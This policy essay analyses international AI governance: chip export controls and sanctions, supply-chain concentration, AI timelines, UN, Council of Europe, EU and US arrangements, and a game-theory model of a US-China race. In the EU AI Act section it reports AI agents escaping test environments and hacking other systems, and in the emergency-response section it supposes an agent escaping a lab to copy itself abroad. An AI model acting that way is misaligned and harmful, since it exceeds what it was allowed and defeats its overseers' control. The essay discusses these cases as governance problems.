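# Coordinating international AI governance and harmonising sanctions before transformative AI

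## What has to be coordinated, and by when

International AI governance consists of the agreements, laws and institutions through which governments try to influence how companies and states develop artificial intelligence. Some of it is meant to prepare for transformative AI, which would change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Governments that expect such AI have reason to negotiate with each other before it arrives, because a badly built system could do harm far from the country that built it, and the first state to develop transformative AI could gain a great deal of power over the others.

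Besides negotiating, governments use two kinds of trade restrictions. Export controls are licensing rules on sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, whoever the buyer is. Sanctions restrict trade, finance or travel for named states, companies or people, to punish them or change their conduct. The peace research institute SIPRI makes a similar distinction, saying that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve common security aims, while a trade sanction has one target and seeks a specific change in its conduct.

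AI chips might be designed by a Californian company, made in a Taiwanese factory and ordered by a data-centre firm in a third country. Under an export control, the exporter first checks whether the chips are powerful enough to be on the control list and whether that destination needs a licence. If both are true, the exporter applies for one, and officials consider what the buyer will do with the chips and whether it might pass them on. An order from a hospital in the same country would go through the same procedure, though it might well get a different answer.

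Under a sanction, the exporter first checks who the buyer is. Suppose the government has sanctioned the data-centre firm for supplying an army at war. The exporter cannot sell that firm even a much weaker chip that appears on no control list, though a competitor across the street can buy the same chip freely. The sanction may also stop banks from handling the firm's payments. It should end when the firm changes its conduct, whereas the export control has no such end point because it never depended on the buyer doing anything wrong.

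In practice, some export controls target particular parties or countries, as sanctions do. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The American chip controls that began in 2018 single out China, whereas the older international control lists name no country.

Harmonisation means making different countries' restrictions cover the same goods, parties and conduct, with comparable enforcement. Without it, a customer barred from buying chips can get around the restrictions. An exporter in a country with no such control can sell the customer an equivalent chip. A permitted buyer can resell chips to the barred customer (diversion). The customer can also use chips over a network without importing them (remote access).

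### Two jobs that get in each other's way

One task is for rivals to agree on what AI nobody will build, what each government will tell the others about its AI development, and how each can verify that the others comply. The rivals are chiefly the United States and China, which have most of the means to develop AI, so agreement depends on talks between Washington and Beijing. A Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that three-quarters worked for employers in one of these two countries, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

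Allies also have to agree on whom to deny chips. This depends on governments such as those of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, each of which can deny only what its own law allows. The aim is often openly competitive. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead.

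If the allies enforce export controls so well that China cannot buy advanced chips abroad, the coalition gains something to trade, which is the usual argument for controls as leverage. But China also gains a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Foreign customs records would not include chips made in China for Chinese buyers, so a later limit on computing power would be harder to verify.

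China has also retaliated. Since 2023, according to SIPRI, it has extended its export controls to critical minerals and the technology for processing them, first in response to American technology restrictions and later to tariffs. It has used such controls against Japan after the Japanese prime minister made remarks about Taiwan. It also restricted certain European companies a day after the EU sanctioned Chinese firms for supplying Russia's arms industry, though China said the reason was the companies' arms sales to Taiwan. SIPRI judges that American and Chinese behaviour both risk eroding the trust that any multilateral cooperation needs.

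Allies can also lose out if the United States relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese limits on AI development. Those that turned away Chinese customers would have given up sales for nothing, and American firms might then make those sales instead. The Trump administration has already used export controls as leverage in trade negotiations with China. In March 2025, the Commerce Department also reportedly restricted staff travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group in which supplier states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

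SIPRI advises Europe and the middle powers to avoid coercive controls and repair the common institutions. It concedes that China might keep using its controls coercively even if everyone else stopped. That matters because the case for restraint is much weaker if restraint achieves nothing.

### Why governments reach for compute

An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. People can emigrate, and anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost. Compute requires chips, which someone has to make, ship and plug in. Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), so a buyer refused by one seller cannot easily find another. Most importantly, very few companies can make them.

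Controlling compute gives only partial control over AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The improvement came from better selection of training data. Theft could also weaken chip controls. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a very advanced American model built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. It would still need chips to run the model at scale. Denying a rival chips therefore probably slows it and limits how widely it can use AI, but doesn't guarantee that its best model will remain less capable.

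### Who holds the chip supply chain

**Chip design** is mostly American. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Huawei, the main Chinese entrant, has a small but growing share.

**Fabrication**, the manufacture of the chip itself, is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The next step, packaging, joins the processor to its memory and also happens almost entirely in Taiwan. American chip designers and their customers therefore depend on an island that China claims.

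**Lithography machines** print the circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Japan's Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in older types. Dutch export policy therefore matters far more in this field than the country's size would suggest.

**High-bandwidth memory** consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it.

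**Data centres** house the finished chips. The United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country. Some have little to do with AI, so computing capacity is a better measure. According to Epoch AI estimates reported by Newsroom America, the US received about 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, China 10%, and all other countries 18%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share of chips is higher, at around 18%, but export controls and a reliance on weaker chips reduce its share of computing power. China has three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

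An older Epoch AI figure put China at 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025. Comparing it with the 10% cannot show a decline, because the 15% covers clusters that already existed and the 10% covers new capacity over four and a half years. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the group bases its import estimates on customs and domestic production data. These estimates may well count diverted chips towards the wrong country, because smugglers do not declare them accurately.

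Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An agreement that bound these five American companies would cover most of the world's capacity. China's strength is at the other end of the supply chain, in raw materials. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Each side can therefore hurt the other, and neither can easily make advanced chips without foreign goods.

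### How much time there is

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by "time horizon". It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year, to around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

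A 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any 27-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and that the tasks are tidier than most real work. The trend itself looks solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious doubt, using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use their models. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than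 Google's.

Forecasters disagree mainly about how much weight to put on the trend. Lifland and colleagues now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A forecast that relies this heavily on one wide estimate could change again, as it did in November. In August, the most bullish member of the group had put even odds on this milestone arriving before 2029.

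The longer dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026. It asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) said 2047.

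There may be less time than these dates suggest. In the same survey, the experts gave an average probability of 70% that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least as great as electricity's. That is much closer to what "transformative" means here than the test about occupations is, and the date is a decade earlier. The panel may also be slow to adjust its forecasts. Its median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

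Arms control gives some idea of how long governments need.

| Agreement | Negotiated by | Formal talks began | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | US, UK, Soviet Union | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Many states | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | US, Soviet Union | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 |
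| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | US, Soviet Union | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Many states | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Many states | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force |

Ratifying a treaty takes months when two or three powers are involved and years when the whole world is, but the negotiations beforehand are slow in both cases. If talks on an AI treaty opened now and went as fast as those on anti-ballistic missiles, the treaty would take effect in late 2029. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would take effect in 2043. Both dates are before the panel's median date of 2050 but well after 2027.

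AI would keep changing during the negotiations. The missile talks lasted 30 months. Over 30 months at present rates, METR's time horizon would grow about 300-fold, and the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI estimates is growing 3.3-fold a year, would grow about twentyfold. These figures are extrapolations rather than predictions, but a numerical limit that negotiators settled on in the first month could be useless by the time they signed the agreement.

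Export control regimes are quicker to set up, because they are informal groups with nothing to ratify. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996, two years after the closure of the Cold War body through which Western allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. Updating these regimes is harder, because members decide by consensus. Additions to the control lists can take a long time even when every member is willing, and Russia, which belongs to three of the four regimes that SIPRI describes, has been vetoing new items. Several major proposals at Wassenaar have failed since 2022, but members still discussed semiconductor and quantum-computing controls there, and some then adopted them under their own national laws.

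## Taking stock of the agreements and institutions that exist

Governments have created many AI institutions since 2023, but very few of them could stop anyone from building an AI system. The table shows, as of early December 2026, who belongs to each institution, what members must do, whether that duty is legally binding, who checks compliance, and what happens to a member that doesn't comply.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it obliges | Binding? | Who checks | After a breach |
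|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | One summary of the research each year | Only on the panel | UN members hear updates | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing beyond discussion | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Protecting human rights and democracy when AI is used | Yes, once in force | National overseers, plus reports to the other parties | Negotiation |
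| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments and companies that volunteer | A code of conduct and reports on it | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| AI summits | Governments that endorse each declaration | General aims | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Network of AI safety institutes | National institutes, including those of the US and UK | Technical cooperation | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts from more than 30 countries | Nothing; it reviews evidence | No | Nobody | Nothing |
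| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 countries, led by China | Cooperation in general terms | A signed agreement, with no specific duties reported | Not settled | None reported |
| EU AI Act | EU states, and companies anywhere that sell AI there | Safety and transparency duties | Yes | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Fines or loss of market access |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, monitoring, audits, board review | No | Auditors the companies hire | Nothing specified |
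| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Governments at a UN arms conference | Drafting rules within two years | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Of the entries in the table, only the EU AI Act is both in force and backed by an authority that can punish violations, and it is one region's law. None of them sets a limit on AI development that both the United States and China have accepted.

### The United Nations

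In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to discuss the subject. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel can therefore tell governments how serious a risk is, but not what to do about it.

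The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. They presented a first report in July 2026 and kept strictly to this mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because doing so would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

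Their caution did not satisfy the US government. The Inquirer quotes an American official, Lovelace, as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Lovelace also objected to how the UN had chosen the panel's members. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the 40 were chosen. If the United States objects this strongly to a panel that can only summarise research, it is unlikely to accept a UN body that can inspect its laboratories.

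An annual report is also slow for this subject. The panel wrote that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, and METR's November figure for the doubling time is shorter. Between annual reports, the panel will publish briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The work on governance instruments could be useful to negotiators.

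The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members, though CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, which records the discussion and contains no commitments.

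The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help with acquiring computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. A separate UN-backed body launched that month, the AI for Good Global Commission, includes heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic. It chose the 2.2 billion people who are still offline as its priority. Most governments seem more worried about missing out on AI than about the harm it might do, so a global agreement that only restricted AI would offer them little.

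The Dialogue may not last. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the Dialogue meets "recurrently", but Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's mandate runs for three years.

### A treaty that needs four more ratifications

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It has written a framework convention on AI and human rights, which it calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026).

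The convention does not yet bind anyone. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU completed on 15 May. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members such as the United Kingdom, Norway or Ukraine. The convention would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if the last ratification came on 10 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

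The United States signed the Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. China has not signed and would need an invitation, because only the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to write the convention can sign without one. The Council can invite other countries only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party consents.

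Even in force, the convention would do little about transformative AI, because of what it leaves out:

- A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests.
- National defence is outside it altogether.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

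If a city used AI to decide who receives housing benefit, the convention would require the government to assess and document the risks and make sure that a rejected applicant could contest the decision. If an intelligence agency in the same country trained a model to break into foreign power grids, the government would not have to apply the convention to that project. A private laboratory training the most capable model in the world would probably be outside the convention until it made the model available, except where its tests put people's rights at risk.

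The convention also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine chose the permitted alternative of "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act.

To check compliance, each party appoints its own independent overseer and reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, then periodically. The convention provides for no foreign inspectors. If two parties disagree about what it requires, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave in three to four months.

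The clause that goes furthest requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. However, each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and is not required to act on its assessment.

### Summits, institutes and company reports

Governments have also met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, then in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk. The New Delhi Declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, which MeriTalk notes is close to the Trump administration's position. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of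 the speech by Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation.

At the same summit Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world "urgently" needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. He was asking for an international body with real authority, an idea the US government was rejecting.

The United States signs international AI texts when they are about growth. In September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed American-backed principles that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued at the same time, opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. This shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on a non-binding text that requires no concessions from either, but it is weak evidence about whether they could agree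 on limits.

The summits have left behind two more durable things. One is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries produced the 2026 edition. The report has no authority over anyone, but it is more specific about danger than most diplomatic texts. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), the report found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and it found no credible way to verify what developers say about their models' capabilities, training runs or safety measures.

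The other is a network of national institutes that study and test advanced AI. The United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada all have one. China's counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Network, is not properly part of this group. The institutes have technical staff, which the UN bodies mostly lack, but their work depends on what their governments let them see.

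That access can be shaky, as it is for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the institute's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new scheme would connect to the institute's testing. If it doesn't, the most important early tests of American models may be run by agencies that share much less with their foreign counterparts.

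The G7's Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, deals directly with companies. It has a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a framework through which companies report how they follow the code. The G7 updated this framework in May 2026 to include more data sources, alongside efforts to get companies to use the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents. A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, where they had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, but none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process.

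The OECD's work may still matter. Countries that mean different things by an "incident" can make little use of each other's warnings, and a common classification would help. But a company can decline to report, or report only what makes it look good, and no one is responsible for checking.

### China's organisation and America's club

China has started its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing.

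The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but not the United States or its main allies. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the agreement as promoting AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", with respect for the purposes of the UN Charter. It mentions no requirement for members to test a model, report an accident or refrain from building anything. In August SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

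At a Brookings dialogue in July, some Western specialists dismissed WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments, and said that few African countries had taken part. The remark about Africa is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which counts ten African founders, about a third of the total. The criticism about commitments looks right so far. However, WAICO does address what governments told the UN they wanted most. China presents itself there as a partner that helps countries build their own AI, and it already releases open models that they can use.

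The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, and its founding declaration is also non-binding. Neither group seems to demand exclusive loyalty, since Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO and joined Pax Silica within about three weeks. Countries in both groups might be useful go-betweens. Controlled chips might also change hands there, because belonging to Pax Silica does not by itself oblige a country to adopt American export controls.

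### European law and American promises

The EU AI Act is a regional law, but it applies to any company that puts AI on the European market, including American developers. The Act's rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Since then the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

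The EU has also relaxed part of the Act, postponing the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months. The duties on general-purpose models matter more for transformative AI, and they may soon get their first serious test. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

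The Commission may lack the power to investigate these tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Council of Europe convention has a similar exemption, except for tests that could interfere with people's rights. Lawmakers presumably wrote these exemptions assuming that a system in a laboratory can't hurt anyone outside it, which is no longer true. If the lawyers are right, the most enforceable AI law in the world doesn't cover the stage when a dangerous model would first exist.

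The White House Accord covers that stage, but only through promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it "morally binding" and says it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms more sharply as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

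The accord had no dates until December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

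Some of this is well directed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording describes the Hugging Face break-in fairly accurately.

The audits are the weak part of the deal. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also hire them a month before the internal standards are due, so at first an auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it, and no published commitment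 gives the government a say in who the auditor is.

The accord is also limited because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, have not signed it, and neither has any Chinese company. The Chinese government could not treat it as an American commitment in any case, since the US government has promised nothing in it and the companies can withdraw. The accord might still be useful in later talks if its audits produce methods that a foreign government would find convincing.

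### Autonomous weapons

Military AI falls outside most of these arrangements. The Council of Europe convention does not cover national defence, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The main exception is the long-running discussion of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that this took 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

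This is real progress by the standards of the subject, and it shows that the major military powers will at least negotiate about one use of AI. The pace is less encouraging, since a text might be ready only in late 2028 and would still need ratification if it is a treaty. Autonomous weapons are also only a small part of military AI. Rules for them would not obviously cover a model that plans cyberattacks or helps to design a pathogen, and would not limit how capable a model a defence ministry could train.

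### Functions that no body performs

*Global Governance of AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares existing international initiatives across seven areas: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, institutions and compliance mechanisms. It found no initiative that covered compliance mechanisms or emergency response. The comparison predates WAICO's founding and the White House Accord, so it needs checking again.

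The finding on **compliance** still holds for agreements between governments. The strongest counterexample is the Council of Europe convention, which provides for national overseers and reports to other parties. But it is not in force, and each government would report on itself. WAICO has announced no means of checking compliance. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors, but they answer to the companies, and no other country takes part.

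The EU AI Act is an exception if a regional law counts. The Commission can demand answers from companies and punish them, but it can't do the same to governments or to companies that never sell in Europe. A Chinese or American model used only by its own country's army would be beyond the Commission's reach, which is one of the cases that would worry a rival most.

The International AI Safety Report's finding about verification means that even an inspector with full legal powers would lack a reliable way to confirm what a developer had trained. The Future of Life Institute suggests building verification mechanisms into chips, which is one reason hardware control comes up repeatedly in treaty proposals.

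A recent case of **emergency response** involved xAI's chatbot Grok, which in December 2025 began producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, some of them of children. Governments reacted quickly but separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the offices of the social network X, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Just Security argues that this was an easy case, since hardly anyone defends such material, and that the response still failed.

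Parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime run a round-the-clock contact network for police, but it handles specific kinds of law-enforcement request. It would not obviously help if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and began copying itself onto servers in another. Nobody would have to warn the second country, apart from any duty that Washington and Beijing might agree on in their bilateral dialogue. Just Security proposes that the national safety institutes, including China's, commit to sharing data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. The institutes could probably start doing this sooner than anyone could set up a new agency. They would still depend on companies to report incidents to them, and the International AI Safety Report found that leading laboratories have no standard protocol for reporting serious ones. California and New York have at least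 coordinated on how to define a serious incident.

No existing institution is responsible for **setting limits** on AI either. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading American and Chinese scientists agree that AI should not replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The UN panel is not allowed to recommend such limits. The Global Dialogue can record that some participants want them, and the Council of Europe convention leaves each government to decide on bans. No arrangement now in force sets such limits, though several proposed treaties would.

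None of the arrangements in the table makes a country's **access to advanced chips** depend on how safely it develops AI. The governments that can withhold these chips decide who gets them under separate national laws. Outside the EU, a participant that ignored its commitments would lose at most some reputation.

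## Finding what stops rival powers from agreeing

Outsiders cannot easily tell what stops the United States and China from accepting a common limit on AI development. Each government might want a deal but doubt that the other would keep it. Either might prefer to cheat even if the other complied. Or both might accept limits but refuse to let foreign inspectors near their best models. These problems need different remedies. A hotline would not stop a government that intends to cheat, and threats may worsen the distrust of a government that only fears being cheated.

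### A game with two states

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, gives a simple way to tell fear from temptation. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The table uses invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one state.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
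| This state races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If both race, each gets only 2, because both risk an accident and neither pulls ahead. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0, because it falls behind and may still be harmed by an accident.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 3, and that a state thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*. On average, restraint brings it 4*p*, while racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. At 50% confidence, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. At 75%, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75. The state's preferences are the same in both cases, and only its confidence in its rival differs. This is a trust problem, and anything that makes each side more confident that the other will restrain will help.

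If racing alone is worth 5, racing brings 2 + 3*p* on average. Restraint would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state certain of its rival's honesty gets 5 by cheating and 4 by keeping its word. This is a temptation problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance can't solve it, because a trusting rival is easier to cheat.

Penalties can remove the temptation to cheat, but each side must still trust the other to comply. Suppose an agreement gives a 50% chance of catching a state that races alone, and the penalty lowers that state's payoff by 4. The expected penalty is 2, so racing alone is now worth 3 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 each state gets if both keep the deal. Each side still has to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will comply, so penalties work only alongside reassurance. If the chance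 of detection falls to 25%, racing alone is worth 4, the same as keeping the deal, and the slightest doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. The penalty would have to double to offset the lower chance of detection. The calculation also assumes that only a state that cheats alone is penalised, because two states that are both cheating are in no position to punish each other.

A negotiator can therefore ask whether a government would still race if it knew for certain that the other side was complying. If it would, an agreement needs to penalise racing or reduce the benefit of winning; otherwise, it needs to reassure the government that the other side is complying.

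Real rivals are less evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states in which one is ahead and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. If the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest, and if they fear it too little, both race. At intermediate levels of fear, there can be a trust problem, or the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This last outcome complicates the case for the United States slowing down first.

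Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control of AI is rising. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, from which we can learn little about what Trump or Xi believes. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until it is safe.

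A state's behaviour also affects what its rival expects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing changes the incentives the rival thinks it faces, so a government that races because it expects a race may cause one.

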